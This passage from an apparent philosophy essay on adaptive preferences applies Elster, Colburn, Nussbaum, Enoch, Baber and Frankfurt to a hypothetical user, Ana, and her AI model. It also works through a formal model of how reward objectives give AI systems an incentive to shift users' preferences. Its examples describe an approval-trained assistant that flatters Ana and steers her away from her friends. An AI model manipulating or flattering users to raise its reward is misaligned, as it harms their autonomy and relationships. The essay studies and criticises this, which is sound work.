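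- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the score that the person would give to a step if she were in cognitive state θ.

T covers both the world and the person, so the system's actions can change Ana as well as her circumstances. Because R depends on θ, the same reply can get different scores under different values of Ana's θ.

Since θ includes beliefs and moods, a score can change without the user's preferences changing. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief should usually not count as a change in what someone wants, but they say current methods of learning from human feedback cannot cleanly separate the two.

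In a made-up case with two possible replies and three rounds, Ana at first favours her friends and scores the replies as in the first row below. A single approving reply makes her favour the assistant, and she scores the replies as in the second row for the rest of the three rounds.

| Ana favours | Score for "encourage contact" | Score for "approve of staying in" |
|---|---|---|
| Her friends | 5 | 4 |
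| The assistant | 2 | 9 |

If the assistant encourages contact every time, Ana never changes, and the total is 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. If it approves every time, she gives the first reply a 4, because she still favours her friends then. She gives the next two replies a 9 each, for a total of 4 + 9 + 9 = 22. But by her original scores, three approving replies are worth only 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.

| The assistant always | Total by her scores at the time | Total by her original scores | Total by the scores of an Ana who favours the assistant |
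|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages contact | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Approves of staying in | 22 | 12 | 27 |

When Ana favours her friends, she would want the assistant to encourage contact throughout, including after any change in her, but when she favours the assistant, she would want it to approve throughout. Carroll and colleagues call this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best by every set of scores the person might come to have.

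We can't tell from the numbers alone whether Ana's original scores or her later ones are the right ones. The numbers would be the same if her "friends" were drinking companions and her evenings in were keeping her sober, and then most people would side with the later Ana. To judge between the two, we also need a view about which changes are good or legitimate.

### Whose scores should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which are rules for deciding whose scores a system should maximise. One of them, real-time reward, uses the scores that the person holds at each moment. In Ana's case it favours constant approval, by 22 to 15, even though always using her current scores sounds respectful. They argue that recommender systems trained for long-run engagement come close to this objective. They also prove that, in simple cases with two cognitive states and a change that can't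 be reversed, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's average score after it is higher than the best average she could have without it. For Ana, the average is 9 after the change and at best 5 without it.

Final reward judges everything earlier by the scores the person would give at the end. People often understand a choice better in hindsight, but under this rule the assistant gains most by changing the person who gives the scores, and constant approval wins by 27 to 15. It would win even with a single round, by 9 to 5, because Ana gives her score after the reply has changed her. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) interprets their model the same way.

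Initial reward always uses the scores the person had at the start. It favours encouraging contact, by 15 to 12, and so preserves Ana's preference for her friends. However, it would preserve any other starting preferences just as firmly, an effect called value lock-in. If the developers had first measured Ana's preferences after the change, the assistant would keep approving, and if she later began to miss her friends, it would have an incentive to make her favour the assistant again.

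Optimizing for initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. By his initial scores, the AI should encourage him, but once he becomes a poet, he hates it. The same can happen under what they call privileged reward, in which the designers choose one set of scores to treat as correct. This works if they choose well, but they have to judge which version of a person is right about what that person wants.

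Some objectives instead compare the person with how she would have developed without the AI system. Natural shifts reward uses the scores she would have had in that case, so if Ana would have gone on favouring her friends, the assistant scores best by encouraging contact. This objective leaves room for her to grow up or change her mind, but it gives the assistant no credit for improvements she would not have made alone, and it can still allow unwanted influence, as with the poet. Constrained real-time reward is stricter and forbids any action that would alter the course of her preferences. It would stop the approving assistant, but also the assistant in History C, which offered Ana arguments that she weighed for months.

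The most cautious objective is ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. It allows only courses of action that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among these, it selects one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Suppose the Ana who favours her friends rates silence 5, and the Ana who favours the assistant rates it 3. The Ana who favours the assistant then rates encouraging contact below silence, and the Ana who favours her friends rates approval below silence. No mixture of the two is at least as good as silence for both, so the assistant may only stay silent. It would then not be manipulating her, but it would be of little use.

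The remaining objective, myopic reward, makes the system consider only the present round. This works well in the example because approval scores 4 tonight and encouragement scores 5, so the assistant encourages contact and Ana never changes. Even over two rounds, however, a system that planned ahead would score higher by approving, with 4 + 9 = 13 against 10 for encouragement.

If the 4 is raised to 6, even the Ana who favours her friends slightly prefers to hear approval. The myopic assistant approves because she likes that answer slightly better that evening, and one reply later she favours the assistant. This happens without the assistant planning ahead or gaining anything from her later scores. Shortening a system's planning horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people but not all, and it can leave long-term costs out of the system's decisions. Carroll and colleagues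 give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes people trust the site less later. A system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

With a 6, constant approval is now worth 18 by Ana's original scores, and constant encouragement is still worth 15, so both versions of Ana favour approval and the case is no longer ambiguous. Yet she might enjoy approval every evening and still be horrified at the thought of becoming someone who has dropped her friends. The scores in this example are only for replies, so they leave out what Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such preferences only indirectly.

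### From an incentive to actual behaviour

The model also assumes that the designers know every set of scores a person could come to have and how each action would move her from one set to another, which nobody knows in practice. Some of the objectives also need a "do nothing" option for comparison, which is hard to define for an assistant that Ana has used daily for three years. Carroll and colleagues reply that full knowledge would not settle whose scores should count, so lacking it only makes the problem worse. That seems right, but it supports only the claim that the puzzle exists, not any prediction about real systems. They also set aside commercial pressure, to show that the difficulty remains even for a company that cares only about its users' welfare.

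Their examples are toy cases that show each objective can go wrong. An incentive to influence users means that doing so would earn a higher total reward, but a real system might never find the behaviour that earns it, or other parts of its training might suppress it. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding models over as many as ten steps of conversation and found no clear increase in harm compared with one or two steps, which they attributed to unstable training. The evidence so far is stronger for the short-sighted version of the problem, in which training favours whatever reply pleases people now, than for assistants that steer someone over many conversations towards being easier to please.

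## When is a preference only an adjustment to the options left?

An assistant that satisfies wants it helped to create will look successful on any measure that counts satisfied wants. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, found a similar weakness in utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare overall. Many utilitarians measure welfare by how far people get what they want. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should decide what a society does if those wants have already adjusted to what the society lets them have. A slightly different version of his argument appeared a year earlier in the essay collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982).

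### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and walks away. He stops wanting them because he can't have them, a process Elster calls adaptive preference formation. His indifference is therefore a poor reason to keep the grapes from him, even though doing so does him no harm if we consider only what he wants.

In a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton notes that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration, because the fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour. In a pure case of adaptive preference, he would know they were sweet and just stop wanting them. Elster classes the fox's mistake as wishful thinking, which distorts how a person sees the situation rather than how they evaluate it. Someone who misses a promotion might decide that their superiors fear their ability, which is wishful thinking,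 or that the top job isn't worth having, which is an adaptive preference.

Wanting things you can't have is hard to live with. Elster thinks a drive to reduce this tension changes the fox's preference "behind his back", without his deciding to change it. The drive also tends to overshoot, so that people end up wanting even less than they could get.

Elster uses the Industrial Revolution to show what this means for utilitarians. Suppose industry made people richer but raised their aspirations even faster. The table gives invented scores for how well each way of life would satisfy people's wants.

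| | Pre-industrial life | Industrial life | Richer industrial life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by people before the change | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Scores by people after the change | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A utilitarian who looks only at rankings can't say whether the change was good, because people ranked the first two ways of life in opposite orders before and after it. A utilitarian who compares amounts of satisfaction has to call it bad, because satisfaction fell from 10 to 6. Elster finds that unacceptable. He thinks people were content before because their wants had shrunk to fit a narrow life, and that escaping this can be worth some frustration. Otherwise, he argues, we could solve social problems with tranquillisers. He admits that his argument has a gap, because some of the frustration might come from unrealistic expectations, which a utilitarian could dismiss as irrational.

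If Elster is right, Ana's contentment is weak evidence that she has lost nothing. If her friends moved back and she began to miss them whenever they were busy, she would be less satisfied than she is now but might be better off.

### Learning, planning and manipulation

A preference can match a person's options for reasons other than sour grapes, such as learning. Elster discusses a farm labourer who doesn't want to move to the city but prefers it once he has lived there. If he has learned what city life is like, moving back to the country won't by itself restore his old preference, but it will if he has only got used to the city. In the second case, he prefers whichever life he is living, so we can't tell from his preferences which is better for him.

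This suggests testing for adaptation by bringing back the old options and seeing whether the old preference returns. Elster doesn't treat the result as conclusive. An addiction can also persist after circumstances change back, and someone can lose a learned preference by learning more.

In History A, Ana's friends moved away and she was left with the assistant. If they come back and she soon prefers evenings with them again, her preference may have adapted to their absence, or she may have wanted their company all along and lacked the option. To tell the difference, someone would have to ask her, before her friends return, whether she wants them back. If she still prefers the assistant after they return, she may have learned that quiet evenings suit her or formed a habit that is hard to break.

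Precommitment also makes wants and options match, but people who precommit restrict their own options to suit what they already want. Some couples, for example, marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. The fox's preference, by contrast, results from his restricted options. Elster warns that precommitment can turn into this kind of adjustment. After enough years, a couple might want to stay together only because leaving is so difficult.

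Other people can also shape someone's wants on purpose, which the political theorist Steven Lukes called the supreme exercise of power. Elster agrees that contented subjects are convenient for their rulers, but denies that this explains why the subjects are content. He thinks they adapt because constant frustration would be intolerable. He condemns deliberate manipulation as a violation of autonomy, but considers it a separate process, since the fox's adjustment comes from within.

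The most important contrast for autonomy is with character planning, in which a person deliberately changes their own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Someone who understands why they are frustrated can set out to want something else, acting on a desire about their desires rather than on a drive. Elster says they also tend to look for merits in what they have, while people with sour grapes look for faults in what they can't get. For example, a man in a disappointing marriage might focus on his wife's good points, or he might dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down.

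Usually, though, the only way to tell character planning from adaptation is to look at how the preference formed. History A doesn't show how Ana's did. She resembles the Stoic if she accepted that her friends had gone and set out to enjoy evenings at home, and the fox if her wish for company faded without her noticing.

We can rarely watch a preference form, so Elster also suggests some indirect signs. If a person wants to do something and knows they are free not to do it, a lack of alternatives can't have shaped the want. Wanting many other things they can't have is weaker evidence, since it shows that their wants don't generally shrink to fit their options.

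He also proposes, tentatively, a formal condition. Suppose a person's options change, and write P₁ for "strictly prefers" before the change and P₂ for "strictly prefers" after it. If the person's preferences are autonomous, there should be no two options x and y for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x

Preferences may weaken into indifference, and indifference may turn into a preference, but no preference should reverse. The fox may stop caring about grapes, but if he liked raspberries better than strawberries, losing the grapes gives him no reason to reverse that preference.

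Ana, for example, used to prefer painting to watching films. She could still do both after her friends left, so if she now prefers films, that preference is suspect under the condition. But this could be a false alarm, because she may have painted mainly to show her friends the pictures, or she may have learned over three years of painting that she doesn't enjoy it much. A reversed ranking is therefore a reason to look closer, not proof of adaptation.

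### A missing account of autonomy

All of this is supposed to separate autonomous preferences from the rest, but Elster admits that he has no criterion of autonomy. He can list many processes that produce non-autonomous wants, but he can't conclude that a want is autonomous just because none of them produced it. In the book he settles for treating autonomy as a "mere residual", meaning whatever is left after removing the wants those processes produce.

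Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that Elster's account is circular. Elster uses the list to say what autonomy is, but we need to know what autonomy is before we can say why sour grapes belongs on the list.

The gap also makes it hard to justify treating the fox and the Stoic differently, since both give up wanting what they can't have. Colburn finds three ways of drawing the line in Elster's work and rejects them all:

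- Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process. But character planning has causes too, unless it somehow escapes the laws of nature.
- Adaptation is unconscious. But so is the way most people come to want food or sleep, and there is nothing wrong with those wants.
- In adaptation a drive shapes the preference, whereas in character planning a preference about one's preferences does. But that higher preference can have a dubious origin of its own. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a wife brought up to be obedient, who wants to have only obedient desires and so suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. Her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society with few openings for independent women.

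### Colburn's repair

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Deciding for oneself has two conditions.

The first condition is endorsement, which means that the person would judge the thing valuable if they reflected on it, even if they never have. A gifted pianist who goes into cancer research may never have weighed music against medicine, but could explain the choice if someone asked. The second is independence, which means that nothing interferes with this reflection in a way that stops the decision from being the person's own. This condition is needed to rule out brainwashing, because a brainwashed person could meet the first.

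Colburn argues that covert influence is one thing that destroys independence. An explanation of a preference is covert if it would stop being the explanation once the person knew about it. It isn't enough that they happen not to know. Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film. In the interval people want ice cream, and they would say it is because ice cream is delicious. If one of them found out about the frames, she might still want some for the taste, or she might see the wish as an unwelcome craving. Either way, Colburn argues, the frames would no longer be the whole explanation of a preference she sincerely holds.

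Covert influence undermines deciding for oneself because it makes the person's own reasons irrelevant. If someone practises the harp because they think playing it well is worthwhile, an explanation of their commitment would normally include that reason. But if a cult has brainwashed a recruit, an outsider can explain her devotion without accepting her claim to have discovered the truth. Her reasons played no part in producing the commitment, so she didn't decide on it for herself.

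The fox is in the same position. He can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he realises that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. The Stoic, by contrast, knows why he gave up wanting what he couldn't have, and knowing it doesn't undo the change. Character planning is therefore exempt, as are hunger and tiredness, which still explain what we want when we are fully aware of them.

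Colburn allows for an odd mixed case, in which someone who can't change their own desires asks an expert in covert techniques to do it for them. They knowingly choose the influence, although its method is hidden from them. Ana could similarly ask her assistant to make her keener on evenings out without telling her how, and this might still count as character planning.

Suppose that in History A Ana says, "My friends left, and I got used to it", and remains content. She explains the change correctly and openly, so the influence on her isn't covert, even though she never planned to change. Colburn describes adaptive preferences as always covert, but Ana has adjusted to her options with nothing hidden from her. An anonymous referee made the same general point to Colburn's critic Donald Bruckner. One can defend the theory by saying that only covert adjustments are a problem, and on that reading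 Ana's preference is not a problem so far.

### Is a hidden cause a defect?

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed through covert influence. One of his objections is that a "reason" for a preference can be either its cause or its justification. Hidden frames may have caused someone to want ice cream, but its taste may still justify wanting it.

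In passing, Bruckner distinguishes what first produced a preference from what keeps it going. Finding out about the frames can change why someone still wants ice cream, but not what made her want it an hour ago. So Colburn's claim that the explanation of her preference changes once she knows is more plausible for what keeps the preference going than for what produced it.

Bruckner seems right that a hidden cause doesn't make something a bad thing to want. But Colburn objects that the person didn't decide for herself, and that can be true even if she wants something good. If someone secretly drugged Ana so that she loved exercise, the exercise would be good for her, but she would hardly have chosen it. Bruckner's reply works better against the claim that covertly formed preferences aren't worth satisfying than against the claim that they are less autonomous.

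Colburn could also weaken the claim by adding a repudiation condition, so that covert influence counts against a preference only if the person would reject the preference on learning of the influence. Bruckner sees signs that Colburn is sympathetic to this. The condition would bring Colburn's view closer to John Christman's historical account, in which whether a preference is a person's own depends partly on their attitude to how it arose.

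Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in 2009. He argued that many of the preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing, and that the good ones are those the person stands by after thinking them over. After reading Colburn, Bruckner said he would now be more explicit that the person has to reflect on both what they prefer and how they came to prefer it.

Under this test, Ana's own judgement counts, and making the best of what she has isn't in itself a fault. But the result depends heavily on how well she reflects, because people can endorse foolish or even inconsistent preferences. It would also be odd to require her to know everything about the life she gave up, since nobody knows that much about their alternatives. And the test is incompatible with Martha Nussbaum's view that some things matter to a good life whatever a person has come to want.

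### When the options stay open

History B doesn't fit the fox's case well. Ana's friends are still in town, and she knows she could see them. By Elster's sign, a lack of alternatives can't explain her preference for staying in, though he adds that some other "disreputable" process might.

Elster's account of manipulation concerns people who set out to shape what others want, but the developers in History B only trained the assistant on users' approval. Elster thought that a ruler's interest in having contented subjects couldn't explain how they became content. Training an assistant does link benefit to cause, because replies that earn approval become more common as a result. This can explain why the assistant praises Ana's evenings in even though nobody planned to manipulate her, but it doesn't show that training favours replies because they change what she wants.

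Colburn's account is more useful here because it allows an influence to be covert without anyone intending it. If Ana takes "you needed the rest" as a judgement about her, the praise should lose much of its force once she learns that the assistant would have approved of almost anything. To that extent, its influence is covert. But some people enjoy flattery even when they see through it, and if Ana is one of them, the influence is less covert.

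Convenience doesn't have to be hidden to affect what someone prefers. Ana may know that she talks to the assistant because it is easier than ringing a friend, and still go on doing so. A slow change that comes from ease or familiarity could therefore involve no covert influence. The preference still might not be her own, because Colburn presents freedom from covert influence as necessary for independence but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

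On Bruckner's test, the answer depends on how Ana would react if she learned how the developers had trained the assistant. She might say that she never liked those dinners and is glad to be rid of them, or she might be appalled.

Ana's reasons may also be flawed in a way she hasn't noticed. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some adaptive preferences involve an error in which people change what their reasons mean. Suppose Ana has always said that she wants company that understands her. She used to mean people who could tell when she was fooling herself, and now she means someone who agrees with her. This could happen even though all her old options are still open.

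Over years of daily use, an assistant might gradually make it harder for Ana to see her friends and praise her for staying in. Elster mostly treats an option as either available or not, which makes this kind of narrowing easy to miss. The praise also matters because it helps Ana relieve her frustration, while the fox in the sour grapes fable had to do so alone.

Elster's distinction still makes sense here as a distinction between two causes. We can ask how much of Ana's preference comes from the extra effort and how much from the praise. But the distinction doesn't sort preferences into two separate groups, because a single preference can have both causes.

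The mixture also makes the reversibility test misleading. Suppose that either cause alone would be enough to keep her preferring the assistant:

| | The assistant keeps praising | The assistant stops praising |
|---|---|---|
| Friends are hard to see | Prefers staying in | Prefers staying in |
| Friends are easy to see | Prefers staying in | Prefers going out |

Ana still prefers to stay in if her friends start ringing again but the praise continues, or if the praise stops but her friends remain hard to see. In the first case, it looks as if she has learned what suits her. Her old preference returns only when both causes are gone, so a friend who rings after a year and hears that she would rather stay in can't conclude that she has learned what she likes.

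## Can the content of a preference, or an unjust background, show that it is not the person's own?

The friend who rings Ana might object to what she prefers, however that preference formed. He might think that a chatbot is a poor substitute for people, and that someone who prefers it wants the wrong thing. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, also judges preferences by their content. She argues that some are a bad basis for public policy because the people who hold them accept less than every person should have.

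### Content with too little

One of Nussbaum's examples is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India. The kiln paid women less for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma didn't protest or, in Nussbaum's telling, even waste energy on getting upset, because she knew that nothing would change. Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about it. After a government "consciousness-raising" programme, they were much less content and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

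If contentment were the measure of welfare, the programme would have harmed these women. In the 1980s, the economist Amartya Sen had similarly objected that people who have long been poor or dominated can learn to take pleasure in small mercies. He proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Nussbaum derives a specific list of central capabilities from human dignity and wants national constitutions to guarantee them to everyone, up to a threshold. The list includes bodily health, practical reason, play and affiliation, which is roughly the ability to live with other people and care about them.

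Nussbaum doesn't object to adaptation as such. A child who gives up the wish to fly like a bird has adapted to the options available and is better off for it. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo 2014) explains that Nussbaum distinguishes this child from people like Jayamma by asking what treatment a person has a right to expect. Nobody has a right to fly, but Jayamma has a right not to be paid less because she is a woman.

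This conclusion is about what governments should do. The kiln's owner can't defend the wages by pointing out that Jayamma accepts them, even if her acceptance is entirely her own.

### Harm without a loss of autonomy

Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, defines a preference as adaptive in the worrying sense if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. On this definition, an autonomous person can have adaptive preferences.

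Suppose a woman eats too little so that her husband and children can have more, although there is enough food for everyone. She values the sacrifice and defends it when asked. If autonomy means thinking things over and standing by the result, she may well be autonomous. Yet her preference is a standard example of an adaptive preference, so a test of autonomy would miss it. Khader concludes that identifying such preferences requires a theory of what is good for people.

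In a later chapter, *Adaptive Preferences*, Khader also warns that when outsiders decide that deprived people aren't autonomous, they become especially likely to discount what those people say about their own lives. If they see the woman's defence of her sacrifice as only a symptom, they have little reason to listen to it. But she may know something they don't, for instance that her husband will lose his job if he is too weak to work.

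A difficulty with Khader's approach is that someone has to say what basic flourishing consists of. She thinks a concept of well-being can leave room for different cultures' ideas of a good life. That is plausible for malnutrition, which is bad for people almost everywhere, but it is harder to say how much company a person needs.

### The charge of paternalism

A government with a list of what is good for people could try to impose it on them. Nussbaum guards against this mainly by making it a list of opportunities. A state must ensure that everyone can be well nourished, but a religious person remains free to fast.

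Terlazzo thinks this prevents only one kind of disrespect. Nobody forces the dissenters to live differently. But if the state declares that the list captures what makes a life human, it implies that anyone who sees no value in an item on it is wrong about their own life, and it no longer treats them as an authority on their own good. Terlazzo contrasts the American rule that each state has two senators, which people can accept as a practical arrangement, with the claim that all men are created equal, which divides people into those who believe the truth and those who don't.

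Nussbaum later presented her list of capabilities as one that people with different views of the good life could all accept for political purposes. Terlazzo doubts that Nussbaum kept to this position, because she continued to describe the capabilities as part of what makes a life "fully human".

One could reply that everybody is wrong about something, and that one error doesn't make a person a poor judge of everything else. Terlazzo answers that this is little comfort if the supposed error concerns something central to the person's life. But she is objecting to states, and she accepts that private individuals may think each other mistaken. Ana's sister can believe that Ana undervalues friendship without denying her any respect she is owed.

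Terlazzo's own solution, in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (Terlazzo, 2016), is to place requirements on what a person could have chosen and none on what they end up preferring. In her doctoral thesis, *Adaptive preferences and children's options* (Terlazzo), she says the alternatives must be both live and valuable. A woman who wants her husband to make all the family's decisions may hold that preference autonomously, provided she formed it with a good alternative really open to her. If she had no such alternative, her preference doesn't deserve full deference.

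This avoids calling any way of life non-autonomous in itself, but it still requires a value judgement about which alternatives were good enough to count, and the person concerned may disagree with that judgement. It can also seem harsh on people who had few options but thought hard about them.

A lack of good options also doesn't give others permission to make a person's decisions for them. *Children, Adults, and Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) argues that the best responses to adults with adaptive preferences rely on discussion guided by the adult's own convictions. One example is Simone, a wealthy woman who puts up with costly and painful beauty treatments. She may regard them as an art worth suffering for, or she may know that they improve her chances of finding a partner. A critic can't tell what her reasons are without asking her.

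Children are different because adults may often act for a child's good without the child's agreement, and there is still time to stop the preference from forming. A parent could reasonably limit a ten-year-old's conversations with a chatbot so that the child has friends to compare it with. Limiting Ana's conversations would need a much stronger justification.

### Injustice in the background

Content alone also doesn't easily explain why some selfless preferences seem suspect and others don't. Virginia Woolf described an "Angel in the House" who took the worst piece of chicken, sat in the draught and never had a wish of her own. In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) remarks that we might almost admire the same selflessness in a man who had grown up in a fairly equal society and reflected on how to live.

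*Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), draws the general conclusion that if a preference is genuine and its content is unobjectionable, but consent based on it still seems defective, the fault must lie in the preference's history. Outside influence alone can't be the fault, because it shapes everyone's preferences. This reasoning works only if the consent really is defective. Someone could instead hold that the Angel's consent is valid but her family still treats her unfairly.

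Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, proposes that a preference is not autonomous if unjust conditions that violate the person's own rights shaped it "in the appropriate way", even if the person endorses it. The woman who starves herself lives in a society that wrongs her, and that wrong helped produce her wish.

Enoch offers this as one way a preference can fail, and allows that there may be others. The criterion gives the right result for a teenager who wants above all to be a composer, discovers that she has more talent for philosophy, and comes to prefer philosophy. She has adapted to her limits, but nobody wronged her, so the criterion doesn't count against her new preference.

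According to Pettigrew, Enoch thinks actions based on non-autonomous preferences lose the usual protection against interference. It doesn't follow that anyone should interfere, and Enoch calls it a very tricky question whether the state should.

Pettigrew replies with a counterexample. A gay man in a violently homophobic society prefers to solve his problems alone, but he can't defeat homophobia that way, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists. Over the years, the shared work becomes a large part of the meaning in his life, until he would choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression produced this preference by closing off the option he used to want, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call it non-autonomous.

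Enoch could answer that oppression didn't shape this preference in the appropriate way. It pushed the man into the group, but he then learned from experience what working with others was like. That seems a fair description of the case, but the answer now depends mostly on what "in the appropriate way" means. To define that phrase, we would need to say how a person's own thinking and experience must contribute to the process. An unjust background wouldn't be enough to show that the preference is not the person's own.

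Pettigrew's other objection is that Enoch's account may be circular. In a society whose roles for women involve caring for others and whose roles for men reward self-interest, men and women might grow up with moderate preferences that fit these roles, and the society might satisfy them. Whether the society is oppressive depends partly on whether these preferences are of the bad sort, which on Enoch's account depends in turn on whether the society is oppressive.

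The circularity can be avoided if some injustices don't depend on whether people get what they want. A law that bars women from owning property wrongs them even if they don't want to own any. So Pettigrew's objection is weaker where there is a clear violation of rights than where the only evidence of injustice is that people's wants fit their circumstances suspiciously well.

### Making the best of it

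All these accounts assume that people like Jayamma have come to prefer what they have. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks most of them haven't. In Baber's view, Jayamma would take a better job if anyone offered her one, but she knows nobody will and would rather not spend her life angry about it.

Baber makes the same point about Vasanti, another of the women Nussbaum describes, who stayed with an abusive husband for years because she believed that she would otherwise be homeless. Baber sets out her ranking, from best to worst:

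1. A home and no beatings
2. A home and occasional beatings
3. No home and no beatings

Vasanti thought that only the last two were possible, so she chose the better of them. When her family unexpectedly took her in, she left. Nothing in this suggests that she had ever preferred being beaten.

The argument depends on Baber's definition of a preference as what a person would choose after proper thought and with all the relevant information, which she separates from craving or yearning. A dieter who has stopped craving cheese but would still eat it if it weren't fattening still prefers it. In the same way, Baber says, the women in Andhra Pradesh preferred clean water all along, and then learned that they could get it.

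On this definition, even Elster's fox never changed his preference, since he would have jumped for the grapes as soon as he could reach them. Elster treats the return of an old preference as a sign that it had adapted, while Baber thinks it never went away. They disagree mainly about whether a preference is what a person holds now or what they would choose if they knew more.

Baber grants that people's preferences can really change. During the 1973 bank robbery that gave Stockholm syndrome its name, one hostage begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and she later said that her values had changed. The hostages didn't take the chance to be rescued when it came, whereas Vasanti left as soon as she had somewhere to go. But refusing a new option doesn't prove that someone's preferences have changed, because people who have often been disappointed may not believe the option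 is real.

Baber says that telling poor women they have deformed preferences is "patronizing and insulting". She thinks they need money and decent public services, and that programmes to change their outlook are humiliating. Her objection is a good reason to check whether people lack options before concluding that their preferences are deformed. It is less convincing as a general rule, because her own account implies that people sometimes need information, and the programme in Andhra Pradesh seems to have provided some.

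Dale Dorsey is sceptical for a different reason. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), he argues that a preference being adaptive doesn't explain what is wrong in the troubling cases. The example of the child who gives up flying gives his view some support. If Dorsey is right, we should ask directly whether Jayamma's wages are unfair, or whether Ana's evenings are bad for her. How a preference formed could still affect how much we trust someone who says she is content.

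### Ana's friends and the assistant

Baber's explanation would fit Ana if she talked to the assistant only because nobody else was around. It doesn't fit her in the three histories, because what she wants has changed in all of them. In History B she could phone her friends but doesn't, which makes her more like the hostages than like Vasanti. With a real person, though, it would be sensible to check Baber's explanation first. Someone may turn down an invitation because she doubts that her friends mean it.

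Preferring an assistant to friends doesn't in itself damage the capability for affiliation. Nussbaum wants people to be able to have friendships, and a person who can have them may still choose quiet evenings. But she counts both a person's developed abilities and the outside conditions for using them as parts of a capability. In History A, Ana has lost some of the outside conditions, though she could still meet new people. In History B, she has kept them, but after three years she may have lost the ability to arrange an evening with friends or get through an awkward one. If so, her preference would have damaged the capability indirectly, by leading her to lose these skills.

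There isn't much evidence on whether this happens. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the people who gave up AI could still turn to each other, but few of them had used it mainly for company, as Ana does.

It is also unclear whether Ana's life conflicts with basic flourishing. If she has lunch with colleagues and sees her sister on Sundays, it probably doesn't. If she speaks to almost nobody, then under Khader's account her sister has a specific reason to worry, because the assistant may make Ana feel heard but doesn't give her a friend to look after when he is ill.

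On Terlazzo's account, Ana's preference looks less suspect in History B than in History A, because in B good alternatives were available throughout. This is awkward, since B is the history that bothers people most. Terlazzo could say that an alternative has to be live as well as available. If an assistant approves every time Ana stays in, she might gradually stop thinking of her friends as people she could ring, even though they are as available as before. Her options would then have narrowed only in her own mind, and it would be hard to say in which month they stopped being live.

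To see whether injustice matters, suppose Ana had to leave the neighbourhood where her friends live, either because a flood destroyed her flat or because her landlord illegally evicted her for her religion. In both cases she then turns to the assistant, has the same conversations and ends up with the same preference. Enoch's criterion may count against the preference in the eviction case, but it does not apply to the flood case.

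The injustice clearly affects what other people owe Ana. The landlord can't excuse himself by saying she is happy now, whereas nobody is to blame for a flood. It is less clear that the injustice affects whether the preference is her own, since everything that went on in her mind could be the same in both versions. One could reply that autonomy depends partly on how others treat a person, as relational theories hold. Without a claim like that, the unjust background seems to be a reason to compensate Ana, but not to doubt that the preference is hers.

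In History B, Enoch's criterion applies only if the developers violated Ana's rights, and training an assistant on approval doesn't obviously violate them. Pettigrew's circle is also a danger, because the assistant satisfies the wants it helped to create. If we say that the assistant wronged her because her new wants are suspect, we can't then use that wrong to show that they are suspect. It would help to find a wrong that doesn't depend on her wants, for example if the company had promised her honest advice while knowing that the assistant mostly flattered.

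In History C, Ana weighed the assistant's arguments for months, but she lives exactly as she does in History B. If her life has too little company, that is equally true in both. A judgement based only on content therefore can't explain why most people feel easier about C, though it can still justify concern in either case. Ana's sister can argue that Ana is missing something important while accepting that the preference is Ana's own.

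## Does it matter how a preference was formed if the person endorses it now?

Suppose Ana is content and also approves of being someone who would rather stay in. On a structural account, that could be enough to make the preference her own, whatever produced it. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this kind in 1971. He was writing about free will, but other philosophers have since applied his theory to autonomy.

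### Desires about desires

Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, gives the example of someone who wants both to exercise and to relax, but wants the desire to exercise to win. Roughly, people act of their own free will when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by.

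An unwilling addict fails this test because he takes the drug while wishing that the craving didn't move him. The craving and the wish are both part of his psychology, but he sides with the wish. Endorsement therefore seems to determine which desires are a person's own, because it shows which ones the person sides with. It also allows a desire to be someone's own even when their upbringing or biology caused it.

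But a second-order desire can have a dubious origin too, like the obedient wife's wish to have only obedient desires. If a third-order desire has to approve it, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt responded by requiring "wholehearted" endorsement. If Ana stands behind her preference without reservation, she has no inner conflict for a higher desire to settle.

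### Installing the endorsement

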